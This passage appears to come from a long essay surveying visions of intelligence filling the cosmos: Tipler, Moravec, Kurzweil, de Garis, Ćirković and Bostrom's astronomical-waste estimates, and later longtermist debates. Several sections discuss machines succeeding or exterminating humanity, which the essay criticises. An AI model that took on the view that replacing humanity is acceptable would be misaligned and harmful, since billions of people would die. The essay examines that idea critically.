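Tipler told Horgan that he found his proof only after the 1994 book, but the book already has a section headed "Proof of the Eternal Life Postulate". It defines a universe as physically real only if it contains observers all the way to the end, so a history in which everyone dies "collapses into nonexistence physically the instant life dies out". If the laws of physics in some history would kill all life at a certain moment, Tipler says, then in the history that really exists the laws change at that moment and life goes on.

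This proof depends entirely on the definition. If a disaster killed every living thing in the universe, most people would say that an empty universe remained. Tipler would say that nothing remained, but every living thing would be dead under either description.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whose article on the singularity had prompted Tipler's paper, replied in *The Singularity* that he lacked the expertise to assess the physics but expected most physicists to question key claims, including the claim that the universe must collapse. He also argued that even if the physics is right, the collapse would at most have to be steered by minds that are not based on carbon. Those minds need not be artificial, and they might do it with human-level intelligence or less, so the physics would not require a singularity.

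The requirement also doesn't specify when or where it must be met. In Tipler's simulation, the collapse begins after about 10¹⁸ years, so people could put off building such machines for a million years without breaking any law of physics. By 2007 Tipler thought that intelligent life had probably evolved several times within the visible universe. If so, another civilization could steer the collapse, and the people of Earth could decline to build successors at all.

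Even if the proof worked, it would be useless as a guide to action. If physics guarantees an outcome, it will happen whether people help it, ignore it or try their hardest to prevent it. A worldwide ban on AI would then be harmless, because life would find some way around it.

Tipler gave two reasons why the singularity would be good. One was that no life can survive without it, which doesn't address whether humans survive. The other was that science has an ethical system built into it, so he dismissed the distinction between facts and values as "nonsense". He pointed out that the key words in the physicist Richard Feynman's description of scientific method are moral commands. In *Introduction*, published in the same journal issue as Tipler's paper, Awret (2012) explains that Tipler expected intelligent machines to be honest because they could not do good science otherwise. Awret adds that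 most AI researchers, and Chalmers, lean towards the opposite view, associated with David Hume, that greater intelligence doesn't give a mind better values.

Science needs a kind of honesty, but researchers can report their results truthfully and still kill the animals they experiment on. A machine could be just as careful with its data, and even truthful with other machines, without caring what happened to people.

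Tipler has also contradicted himself on this. According to *Colonising the Galaxies*, he said in his 1994 book that nobody can derive a command from a statement of fact. In 2012 he claimed that the ethics built into science would stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". In 2024 he told Horgan that superhuman AIs could exterminate humanity if they wished, and counted on resurrection to make up for the loss.

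### The "limited value system"

The best-known statement of the scale argument is Tipler's remark in *The Physics of Immortality* (p. 218) that the death of Homo sapiens is an evil "only for a limited value system". He excepts the deaths of individuals, so he claims only that losing the species adds no further evil.

Tipler argued that humans will die out in any case, because the far future will be either too hot or too cold for them. He said that people matter because they "think and feel", whatever kind of body they have. He compared species with sex and race. He noted that people of European descent were having fewer children than others, so humanity's colour was changing, and he called this change "morally neutral". He cared instead about whether civilization kept advancing in knowledge and wisdom.

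The principle behind this is reasonable, and someone who strongly opposes succession could still accept it. An intelligent alien's pain would matter even though the alien wasn't human. But the comparison with race fails in two ways. People of every race think and feel, whereas machines might not, in which case succession would destroy what Tipler valued. A change in birth rates also doesn't kill anyone, but if machines took over by force, billions of people would die, and Tipler's sentence sets those deaths aside.

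The idea that extinction is harmless apart from those deaths is also doubtful. People work on things they expect others to continue, such as languages, sciences, religions and families. If everyone agreed to have no more children, nobody would die early, but much of this work would come to nothing unless the machines continued it.

On the same page Tipler makes the stronger claim that extinction is a "logically necessary consequence of eternal progress". If progress never ends, the limits of the human brain do mean that the most advanced minds must eventually be nonhuman. But humans can exist alongside more advanced minds, just as bacteria have lived alongside more complex organisms for over a billion years. The heat of a final collapse of the universe would certainly kill humans, but that follows from physics rather than logic, and on Tipler's schedule the two could coexist for about 10¹⁸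 years before then.

Moravec came closer to arguing from size alone. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he says that the affairs of future superminds will be to human concerns "as ours are to those of bacteria". By his figures, the visible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ people, so the eight billion now alive would be fewer than one in 10⁴⁸ of them.

A group can become a smaller share of the total without getting any smaller itself. When someone builds a city next to a village, the village loses none of its people or their happiness. People disregard bacteria because bacteria, as far as anyone can tell, have no feelings, rather than because they are small. Human beings would still have feelings in a universe of much greater minds. Being small would count against them only if someone had to choose between humans and those minds, and decided by adding up the lives on each side.

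### A universe that wakes up

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first five run from physics and chemistry through living things, brains and technology to the merger of human and machine intelligence. In the last, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads through all the matter around it. Kurzweil called this "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". His earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, treated how the universe ends as a decision that intelligent beings would make when the time came.

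Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and he didn't think this would be the end of humanity. He regarded the result as human because he saw the drive to go beyond present limits as the essential human quality. But by that definition, a machine that had killed everyone on Earth could still be human if it had that drive.

"Waking up" is a misleading comparison because a sleeping person already has plans and wishes, and may be glad to be woken. A cloud of gas has neither, so it does not benefit from being turned into a computer. Any good in the change would come from the lives that the computer makes possible, and those lives could be miserable. Kurzweil's sequence of epochs is not evidence of a purpose either, since the surroundings of many stars have, as far as astronomers can tell, never got beyond the first epoch.

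Hugo de Garis also wrote about destiny, but he didn't expect everyone to believe in it. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) predicted brain-like computers with millions or even billions of artificial neurons within one or two generations. These would lead to "artilects", or artificial intellects. In *The Artilect War*, he expected artilects to be trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. He told Vice that the people he called Cosmists would want to build artilects because they believe it is "human destiny to progress to that next level." Their opponents, the Terrans, put humanity first. A third group would try to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their brains.

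He told Vice that this third route might take no more than a grain of sand, with one bit on each atom and each bit switching a trillion times a second. Parents could add such a grain to a newborn's brain, and the baby would no longer be human. The number of atoms is large enough, since a grain half a millimetre across has about 5 × 10¹⁸ of them. But if every switch erased a bit at body temperature, the Landauer limit would require about

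5 × 10¹⁸ × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁻²¹ = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ watts

or the output of some fifteen large power stations, inside the baby's head. Nearly all of the switching would have to be reversible.

De Garis took the Terrans' fears seriously. His essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* says they would worry that artilects might one day exterminate humans for being "so inferior and such a pest". If the Cosmists insisted on building artilects, the Terrans would try to kill the Cosmists first, and the Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. De Garis noted that about 200 million people had died for political reasons in the twentieth century, and he expected this war to kill billions.

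A war over artilects makes sense only if the Terrans might win it, so de Garis's forecast implies that artilects are not inevitable. The Terrans have a good case even if artilects would probably be friendly, because the Cosmists would be risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. They can also answer the argument from the dying Sun by pointing out that a delay would matter little. But de Garis has them go to war, and a war that killed billions would cause much of the harm they want to prevent and leave the survivors poorly placed to stop anyone from trying again. They would do better to look for an enforceable agreement first.

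### Salvation in the last chapter

The philosopher Mary Midgley examined the whole tradition in *Science as Salvation* (1992), based on her Gifford Lectures. According to *Pork Pie in the Sky*, an editorial about the book, she studied the last chapters of science books, where scientists turn from argument to myth and fantasy. The editorial lists Dyson, Barrow and Tipler as modern examples and Bernal as an earlier one. Bernal wrote in 1929 that "the stars cannot be allowed to continue in their own way", and that humanity would turn them into efficient heat engines. The editorial reports that Midgley attributed such writers' errors partly to an appetite for power.

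She also demanded more detail from them. A biologist who proposed breeding winged pigs, she said, would first have to explain how to get around a mammal's skeleton. She thought Dyson should have given a similar explanation when he proposed adapting human beings for outdoor life on Mars.

Dyson and Tipler could fairly reply that they had done far more calculation than most prophets, and that wanting power doesn't make anyone's equations wrong. Dyson could add that Weinberg's view of the universe as pointless, which Dyson was answering, is no more a result of physics than his own optimism is. But Midgley's criticism fits Bernal's sentence well, because no measurement of a star could show that people must not let it go on shining. The editorial defends her against the charge of being unscientific by saying that her questions are moral and philosophical. If so, physics alone can't answer them.

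Oppy questioned the predictions themselves. In *Colonising the Galaxies*, he wrote that "co-operative exploration and colonisation has hardly characterised our history", and he saw no reason to expect a different future. He thought it far from certain that humans would survive into the twenty-third century, and very unlikely that life would reach every galaxy. He granted that superintelligent machines could succeed us but thought it unlikely. He wrote this in about 1999, and progress in AI since then has weakened that last doubt more than the others. If the expansion may never happen, a duty to take part in it can't rest on destiny and would need a separate moral argument.

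Oppy also denied that uploading could save anyone. He argued that a computer simulation of a person is only a representation, and that it has no more consciousness than it has flesh and blood. Tipler would reply that some things survive being simulated. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Dyson had raised the question of whether thinking is like addition in this respect when he asked whether consciousness depends on matter or on structure. Oppy treated the answer as obvious without settling it, but people who upload themselves to escape the dying Earth are risking their lives on the assumption that a simulated mind really thinks.

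### Different fates for humanity

The writers who expected intelligence to spread through space disagreed about what would happen to humans. Moravec expected machines to absorb them, Tipler expected them to be resurrected, and Kurzweil expected them to merge with their machines.

Dyson hoped for many kinds of humanity, and he gave no reason for any of them to make way for the rest. That hope fits his "principle of maximum diversity", which Horgan mentions, the idea that the laws of nature make the universe as interesting as possible. If variety is the standard, a universe in which every atom computes might be worse than one with less thought and more kinds of life.

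Machines could satisfy Dyson by leaving the Earth alone. By Moravec's own figures, this would mean giving up one millionth of the storage in this solar system and a negligible part of what they could find elsewhere. The larger the universe available to them, the less they would need this planet. Moravec expected competition to make them take it anyway, because some machine would always want the last millionth. If he was right, humanity would lose its home because the machines failed to agree to give up that small share.

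## How Ćirković and Bostrom turned the visions into sums of value

Moravec and Tipler tried to show that machine minds would fill the universe. In 2002 Ćirković and Bostrom asked how much that would be worth, and how much people lose by starting late. Both estimated how many lives the energy of a large group of galaxies could support, and treated each life as a good that might never exist. Their papers are early versions of the astronomical-value argument, which holds that the number of possible future lives is so large that it should dominate present choices.

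The two papers together opened an online symposium at the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Mark Walker (2002), who edited the journal, announced this on the Extropians' mailing list on 1 June, in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*. Nine days later, he announced that five papers were online and that Max More had agreed to let readers discuss them on the list. The philosophy journal *Utilitas* published Bostrom's paper in 2003.

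### Ćirković's lost moments

Ćirković, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, wanted a way to measure how successful a civilization is. Counting people would be unfair to a civilization whose members lived forever and stopped having children. He therefore borrowed a unit from Bostrom's work on probability, the observer-moment, which is a short stretch of one observer's existence. A civilization's total is

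Θ = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt

where N is the number of observers at time t and σ is the average rate at which each has observer-moments.

In an expanded version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković conjectured that civilizations tend to maximize this total, other things being equal. He called the conjecture highly uncertain, but said maximizing the total need only be one goal among several, because a civilization has to exist before it can pursue anything else. The conjecture is partly a forecast of what civilizations will do and partly a moral claim, which Ćirković used to warn people that they might be doing the wrong thing.

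He used a story to explain why timing matters. The astronomers of an imaginary civilization believe that they live in an open universe without event horizons, where thought can go on forever. Their total value would be infinite however late they started colonizing, so they concentrate on art and the quality of life. Then new observations reveal a cosmological constant, which makes the total finite, so they need to start colonizing early.

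To estimate the cost of delay, Ćirković considered the Local Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and the Virgo Cluster. He assumed that humans are the first technological civilization in it and that they will eventually use all its energy for computing. He also assumed that colonization will follow the same course whenever it begins, so a late start loses whatever the stars radiate in the meantime. The number of bits lost in a time t is

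I = qLt / (kT ln 2)

where L is the supercluster's light output, q is the fraction of the energy that the computers put to use, and T is their temperature. Ćirković set L at 10¹² times the Sun's output and T at 2.73 K, the temperature of space. With q at a conservative 0.1, a century of delay loses 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. He divided this by 10²³ bits, Dyson's figure for the complexity of a human being, and concluded that each century costs 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes. He labelled the equation with three exclamation marks.

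The last step is a mistake, because the result is a number of moments, not lifetimes. Dyson's 10²³ bits is what a person processes in one moment of consciousness, about a second. Dividing by the roughly 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds in a century reduces the loss to about 1.6 × 10³⁷ hundred-year lives. The temperature is also too low, because a computer as cold as space cannot get rid of its heat. At 30 K the loss would be about a tenth as large.

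Observer-moments come from the debate over the doomsday argument, which threatens any sum of this kind. Ćirković explains the argument with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone who draws number 7 without knowing which urn it came from can be 99.999% sure that it was the one with ten balls. The argument treats your place in the order of births, about sixty billionth, like the number on the ball. If totals of 100 billion and 10¹⁸ people who will ever live seemed equally likely at first, the smaller is now ten million times as probable. The larger future contains ten million times as many people, so the two effects cancel and its size no longer makes it more important.

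Ćirković set the doomsday argument aside. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption can do the same, because it gives more weight to theories with more observers, which exactly offsets the doomsday effect. Someone who rejects the assumption needs another answer to the argument before relying on the sums.

### Bostrom's lost lives

Bostrom thought that Ćirković's method was too optimistic for a lower bound, because no known technology comes close to using a star's energy so efficiently. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started instead with computers that someone had at least outlined. He took 10¹³ as the number of stars in the supercluster, 10⁴² operations a second as the computing power that each star could supply, and 10¹⁷ operations a second as the power of a human brain. The number of minds that could run at the same time is then

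10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each of them lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ for each second. Bostrom gives the figure per second as about 10²⁹. Settling the supercluster would take tens of millions of years even at nearly light speed, but this doesn't change the loss, because a late start delays every later stage by the same amount.

Bostrom wrote that simulated surroundings would take little more computing than the minds, citing his own paper on the simulation argument. If the surroundings took a thousand times as much computing as the minds, the ratio Moravec assumed for storage, the loss would fall to about 10³⁵ lives a century.

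Both estimates are roughly what one gets by dividing the light of the supercluster by the power of a living brain, about 20 watts. Ćirković puts that light at about 3.8 × 10³⁸ watts, which would give each of Bostrom's 10³⁸ minds about four watts. Ćirković's corrected figure leaves about 24 watts for each mind.

Bostrom also gave an estimate that doesn't require minds in computers. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. This makes his argument harder to refute than most of the older schemes. Only the larger figure assumes that a computer can support a mind, and neither assumes that a copy of a person is that person.

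On the mailing list, a member named Hal objected that Bostrom had assumed the supercluster was unoccupied. Bostrom agreed that life that had spread through one galaxy would very probably go on to the others, and said he had chosen the supercluster because it was large enough to make his point. In the published version he added that the larger the region, the harder it is to be sure that nobody else will get there first. If others would settle the same stars anyway, a delay on Earth would waste much less.

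### What they took from the earlier writers

The references and acknowledgements in the two papers show which earlier ideas their authors used.

| Earlier writer | In Ćirković's 2002 paper | In Bostrom's 2003 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dyson | 10²³ bits for a human being, the scaling of thought with temperature, and shells around stars | No citation |
| Tipler | Von Neumann probes, and the Omega Point as another way to treat subjective time | No citation |
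| Sandberg | The effect of technology on the number of observers | No citation |
| Hanson | *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, in the reference list | Thanks for comments |
| Bradbury | Thanks for advice | 10⁴² operations a second per star |
| Moravec | No citation | A lower estimate of the brain's power, and forecasts of rapid technological change |
| Kurzweil | No citation | The brain's power, and similar forecasts |
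| Drexler | No citation | Molecular nanotechnology, and similar forecasts |

The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule. Bostrom cites Drexler's book *Nanosystems* for the technology needed to build Bradbury's star computers.

Ćirković thanked Bostrom for discussions that had improved his paper, and Bostrom thanked Ćirković for comments. Bostrom also quoted Ćirković's result as at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, which repeats the confusion of moments with lifetimes. A number in Bostrom's paper therefore depends on Dyson's figure of 10²³ bits, although Bostrom doesn't cite Dyson.

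Bostrom's calculation resembles Moravec's count of cities, but the references don't show that he got the idea from it. He cites Moravec's book *Robot* only for the brain and for forecasts. The calculations also differ, since Moravec counted how many people could be stored in matter and Bostrom estimated how many minds could run.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom estimated that bringing colonization forward by one second would add about 10²⁹ lives. Few other charitable causes could do as much good, so speed at first seems more important than almost anything else.

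But by the same numbers, failure is far worse than delay. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such a disaster would destroy nearly all of the future's value. A delay would waste only a small part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today can probably change the date of colonization only by years or decades. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

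He didn't show the steps, but they are short. Suppose that colonization has a probability P of succeeding and that, if it starts now, the settled region will support life at a constant rate for T years. A safer plan raises the probability by ΔP but starts D years later. The two plans have the same expected number of lives when

(P + ΔP) × (T − D) = P × T

which gives

D = T × ΔP / (P + ΔP)

A probability can't be greater than one, so D is at least T × ΔP. If T is a billion years and ΔP is one percentage point, D is at least ten million years.

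This result does not depend on the number of lives per century. It would be the same for 10³⁸ digital minds, 10²³ biological humans or a single village, as long as the future lasted a billion years. The huge numbers matter only when someone compares the distant future with something else, such as poverty today. For a person who simply adds up expected lives, these numbers make both speed and safety far more important than ordinary causes, and the length of the future makes safety more important than speed. Bostrom told utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

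Ćirković had reached a different conclusion, warning that a cautious approach to colonization could lose a "substantial fraction" of all the observer-moments humanity might have had. His own numbers don't support this for any delay people now have to consider. If the supercluster's stars kept shining at their present rate for ten billion years, a century's delay would lose one part in a hundred million of the total.

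He did mention existential risk, but as a further reason to hurry, because a civilization confined to a small region is easier to destroy. This turns out to be a better argument than his main one. Suppose that waiting n years makes colonization safer and so raises its chance of success by s. Suppose also that each of those years brings a chance b of a disaster that a civilization spread over many stars would have survived. As long as all these chances are small, waiting is worthwhile roughly when

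s > n × (b + 1/T)

With T at a billion years, wasted starlight adds only one part in a billion per year. If natural disasters had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each century, b would be one in 100,000 per year, or ten thousand times as much. Bostrom's argument therefore favours whichever pace is safer, which may not be the slower one. That depends on whether new technology creates more danger than it removes.

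To reach his conclusion, he also assumed that a life counts as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one, and as much in the distant future as now. He thought both assumptions could be relaxed. For example, if variety is part of what makes the world good, each additional person might add less variety than the last, but the rest of their value would still add up.

The assumption about time is harder to relax. Bostrom said that "some degree" of discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the later they come, would not change the conclusion. If the discount rate is fixed, that is true only if the rate is tiny. At 1% a year, 10³⁸ people living ten thousand years from now would count for less than one person alive today, and most of the supercluster would take millions of years to reach. Each year's delay would also reduce the value of the whole future by about 1%, so reducing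 risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year rather than ten million. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject such discounting.

He also set aside the possibility that people's actions now could affect infinitely many others. If Dyson or Tipler had been right that thought can go on forever, the total value would be infinite whether colonization began today or in a million years, so comparing the totals would not show which was better.

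### If only existing people count

Many people don't believe that failing to create a happy person is a loss. Bostrom therefore considered a "person-affecting" form of utilitarianism, in which people's main duties are to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, the missing 10³⁸ lives are no reason to avoid extinction, because the people who would have lived them never exist to be deprived.

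Giving weight to people who will exist anyway changes little. Bostrom pointed out that any action with a large effect on the future also changes who is born, for instance by affecting which sperm fertilizes which egg. The people born after a delay would not have existed without it, so the delay has not made any of them worse off.

The remaining harm is to people alive now. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives, or 240 billion years of life. He considered this a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who accepted this view would treat existential risk as very important, but would have to compare it with those problems case by case.

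The result changes if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to give this a probability below about 1%, since predictions about technology are so often wrong. He mentioned a technological singularity, citing the writer Vernor Vinge, and nanotechnology that could reverse ageing, citing Freitas. Even a 1% chance of an astronomically large benefit could be enormously valuable.

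It is less clear that any one person could benefit that much. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he suggested that advanced technology could turn resources into greater mental powers and billions of years of subjective life, whose benefits might not diminish as quickly as those of extra money.

If only existing people count, speed matters a great deal as well as safety, because those who die of old age before the technology arrives get nothing. About 1% of people die each year. If everyone who lived long enough would share the benefits, a year's delay would mean that about 1% of people miss out, which is about as bad for existing people as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. For a utilitarian who counts every possible life, avoiding that extra percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. This utilitarian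 and someone who counts only existing people could therefore agree on every fact about a new technology and still disagree about whether to spend another decade making it safe.

### Who inherits the stars

Tipler and Moravec both thought people could do little to change the expansion of machine minds. Bostrom's argument matters only if they were wrong, because if success were certain, its probability P would already be one and nobody could raise it. He thought people could lose the chance to colonize space, and that reducing this risk should be their highest priority.

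He also did not value expansion for its own sake. His sum counts "sentient beings living worthwhile lives", along with anything else that has value. If nobody inside Moravec's bubble of Mind were conscious, filling the supercluster with it would add nothing to the number of lives, and if its inhabitants were miserable, the result would be worse than empty space. Machines that killed humanity and left only unconscious computers would cause an existential disaster, however far they spread.

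Bostrom considered it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living. Most people think lives today are worth living, and a civilization able to colonize a supercluster could probably provide at least decent conditions, though it might not want to.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life from Earth, which need not be human. If machines replaced humanity and lived happy conscious lives, his total would hardly change. At about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, the deaths of six billion people would reduce it by as much as a delay of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Someone who only adds up lives therefore has almost no objection to succession itself and needs to worry only about what the successors are like, while someone who gives priority to existing people has a very strong objection, because those people would die.

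In other respects Bostrom kept the older picture. His main estimate is based on digital people, and he assumes that their civilization can settle whole galaxies, though his notes cite no study of how to travel between stars. He also treats matter and energy as raw material for minds. The paper opens with suns "heating empty rooms". Bernal had not explained why the stars should be put to use, and Bostrom's reason is that the lives they could support would be good. Someone who thinks that creating a happy person does no good to anyone would not consider unused starlight a waste.

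## Later estimates of the future's value and the disputes over them

In 2003 Bostrom counted only the lives that one supercluster could support. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he included every star that probes from Earth could reach, calling these humanity's "cosmic endowment", and estimated that they could support 10⁵⁸ lives. Philosophers have since argued about whether estimates like this should determine what people do now.

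### How Bostrom reached 10⁵⁸ lives

Bostrom's calculation, which *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints, starts from the stars within reach of probes like Armstrong and Sandberg's. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put their number at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Bostrom first counted biological people. If one star in ten has a habitable planet, each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and a life lasts a century, the total is

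10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10³⁵ lives

For digital minds, he put a Dyson sphere around each star. He assumed that it could power 10⁴⁷ operations a second and that a typical star shines steadily for 10¹⁸ seconds, which gives

10²⁰ × 10⁴⁷ × 10¹⁸ = 10⁸⁵ operations

Running a copy of a human brain for a century takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, so there would be enough for 10⁵⁸ lives.

Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because reversible or colder computers could do more. But 10⁴⁷ operations a second is almost exactly the Landauer limit for the Sun's output at room temperature. In 2003 he had allowed each star only 10⁴², which would make the total 10⁵³.

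Moravec's figures for the visible universe also come to 10⁵⁸ people, but this is a coincidence, because his total is for a single moment and Bostrom's is for the whole future.

### Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. Its estimates of the future population come from a report by Toby Newberry. The table compares them with Bostrom's estimates, including one from 2013 that assumes everyone stays on Earth.

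| Estimate | Assumptions | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth | 10 billion lives a century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, Earth | A billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth with digital minds | 10¹⁴ lives a century for a million years | 10¹⁸ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Solar System | 10¹⁹ lives a century for 10 billion years | 10²⁷ |
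| Greaves and MacAskill, Solar System with digital minds | 10²³ lives a century for a billion years | 10³⁰ |
| Bostrom, all reachable galaxies | A billion people around one star in ten for a billion years | 10³⁵ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way | 10²⁵ lives a century for 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way with digital minds | 10³⁴ lives a century for 10 trillion years | 10⁴⁵ |
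| Bostrom, all reachable galaxies with digital minds | 10⁸⁵ operations, 10²⁷ for each life | 10⁵⁸ |

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of future biological human lives in a single galaxy is larger than Bostrom's estimate for all the reachable galaxies. They assume a future ten thousand times as long as his and far more people around each star. Assumptions about how long humanity lasts and how densely people live can therefore affect the total more than how much of the universe they settle.

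The expected number of future lives is the sum of each scenario's total multiplied by its probability, and the largest scenario usually accounts for most of it. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way alone contributes 10³² lives. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) put the expected number at about 10³⁰. Greaves and MacAskill used 10²⁴ as their main estimate and repeated their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure is for a future with no space settlement or digital minds.

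They then compared malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, with three ways of reducing extinction risk.

| $100 spent on | Lives gained if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

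In the last column, only AI safety does better than bed nets, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that there was a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that a billion dollars would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They said there was no hard quantitative evidence for estimates of this kind. They also relied on AI safety being neglected. In 2021 they knew of only one major foundation that focused on it, with spending of under $30 million a year. The more people spend on the problem, the less another billion is likely to achieve.

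### A future that keeps its risks

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that totals like these ignore the chance of dying out along the way. Suppose that people fill the Milky Way immediately, with 10²⁵ lives a century, and that every year brings a 0.22% chance of extinction. That is 20% a century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for the present century. The expected number of lives is then

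10²⁵ × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 4 × 10²⁵

instead of 10³⁶. At 0.1% a century, it is still only 10²⁸.

Even this is too optimistic, because nobody could fill the galaxy immediately. A ship would need at least 100,000 years to cross it, and with a 20% risk each century, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 10⁹⁷. Nearly all the expected lives would therefore be on or near Earth. At ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future lives on Earth is about 40 billion, which is 25 orders of magnitude below the Milky Way total.

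Dyson and Tipler wanted life to last forever, but this is impossible if there is a constant risk of extinction, however small. Dyson's alarm clock had the same problem, since any constant risk of failure would eventually stop it.

Constant risk also limits what safety can achieve. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad supposes that each century of human life has value v, and that people reduce this century's risk r by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. They raise the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting the centuries that may follow, so the gain is

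fr × v/r = fv

The value of reducing the risk does not depend on its starting level. Halving it for a hundred years is worth half a century of human life, whether it started at 20% or at 2%, and removing it completely for the same period is worth just one century.

Thorstad applied this to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's well-known 2017 estimate of the cost of preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed 10¹⁶ future years of life, and one of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year saved. Thorstad assumed that the risk of extinction is 20% per century and that the spending makes only this century safer. This raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year saved, compared with about $100 by his estimate for the best global health charities.

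Bostrom's rule that one percentage point of safety is worth ten million years of delay also depends on the assumption that the future will last a billion years. If the future can be expected to last about 500 years, the same calculation gives five years of delay.

The usual reply is that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization's power has outgrown its wisdom, and thought that those who survived it might be fairly safe. Thorstad agrees that such a fall in risk could make safety extremely valuable. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because people would almost certainly die out before the period ended. He also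 doubts that the risk will drop so far, since technology created the danger and will keep advancing.

Ćirković argued that settling space also makes a civilization safer, because one spread over many stars is harder to destroy. This argument holds for asteroids and local wars but is weaker for hostile machines, which could follow the settlers.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, argues that the case for safety doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall, only some real probability that it will. A one-in-a-million chance that humanity reaches near-perfect safety and fills the Milky Way brings the expected number of lives back to 10³⁰. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against anyone who is sure that the risk will stay high, but much weaker against someone who is unsure. That person's case for safety depends mostly on an unlikely outcome.

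### Room that nobody fills

Thorstad's third objection is that people may not want to fill the available space. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most developed countries. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if current trends continue, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any disaster.

Moravec would have answered that whoever keeps multiplying ends up with the territory. Thorstad points out that children don't reliably inherit their parents' wish for large families, so groups with high fertility may not keep it. That is a good answer for humans, but a program that copies itself passes on its goals almost exactly. Thorstad says that digital populations might behave quite differently and leaves them out.

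### Whether present acts have lasting effects

Even if the future is enormous, people today may be unable to change it. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers the possibility that their influence fades over time. People might make good institutions more likely in a hundred years without making them more likely in a million.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that extinction is different because it is permanent. If people prevent it, the difference could last as long as humanity does. But a later disaster could still cancel that difference, and Tarsney built a model to test how much this matters. In it, an event that wipes out the effect of today's action has a chance r of happening each year. Meanwhile, settlers spread from Earth at speed s. The number of stars they hold grows as the cube of time, so as long as most of the value comes from other stars in our galaxy,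 the expected gain is proportional to

s³ / r⁴

According to Thorstad, Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on survival with spending it on something certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. If settlers move at a tenth of light speed, spending on survival is better when r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century.

Thorstad thought that speed was unrealistic. If settlers take a thousand years to develop each planet before moving on to the next star, five light years away, they advance at only 0.5% of light speed. That is about the pace Freitas's thousand-year copying cycle would allow. Expanding twenty times more slowly makes the gain 8,000 times smaller, so r has to be about nine times lower to compensate. Tipler's choice of 90% of light speed therefore greatly affects the value of the future as well as the date of settlement.

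In the paper, published in *Synthese* in 2023, Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust if people simply choose the option with the highest expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Someone who always maximizes expected value should choose a one in 10²⁰ chance of creating 10³⁶ lives over saving a million people for certain. The gamble will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it is worth 10¹⁶ lives on average. Philosophers call this willingness to base decisions on tiny probabilities "fanaticism", and many think a theory that requires it is flawed.

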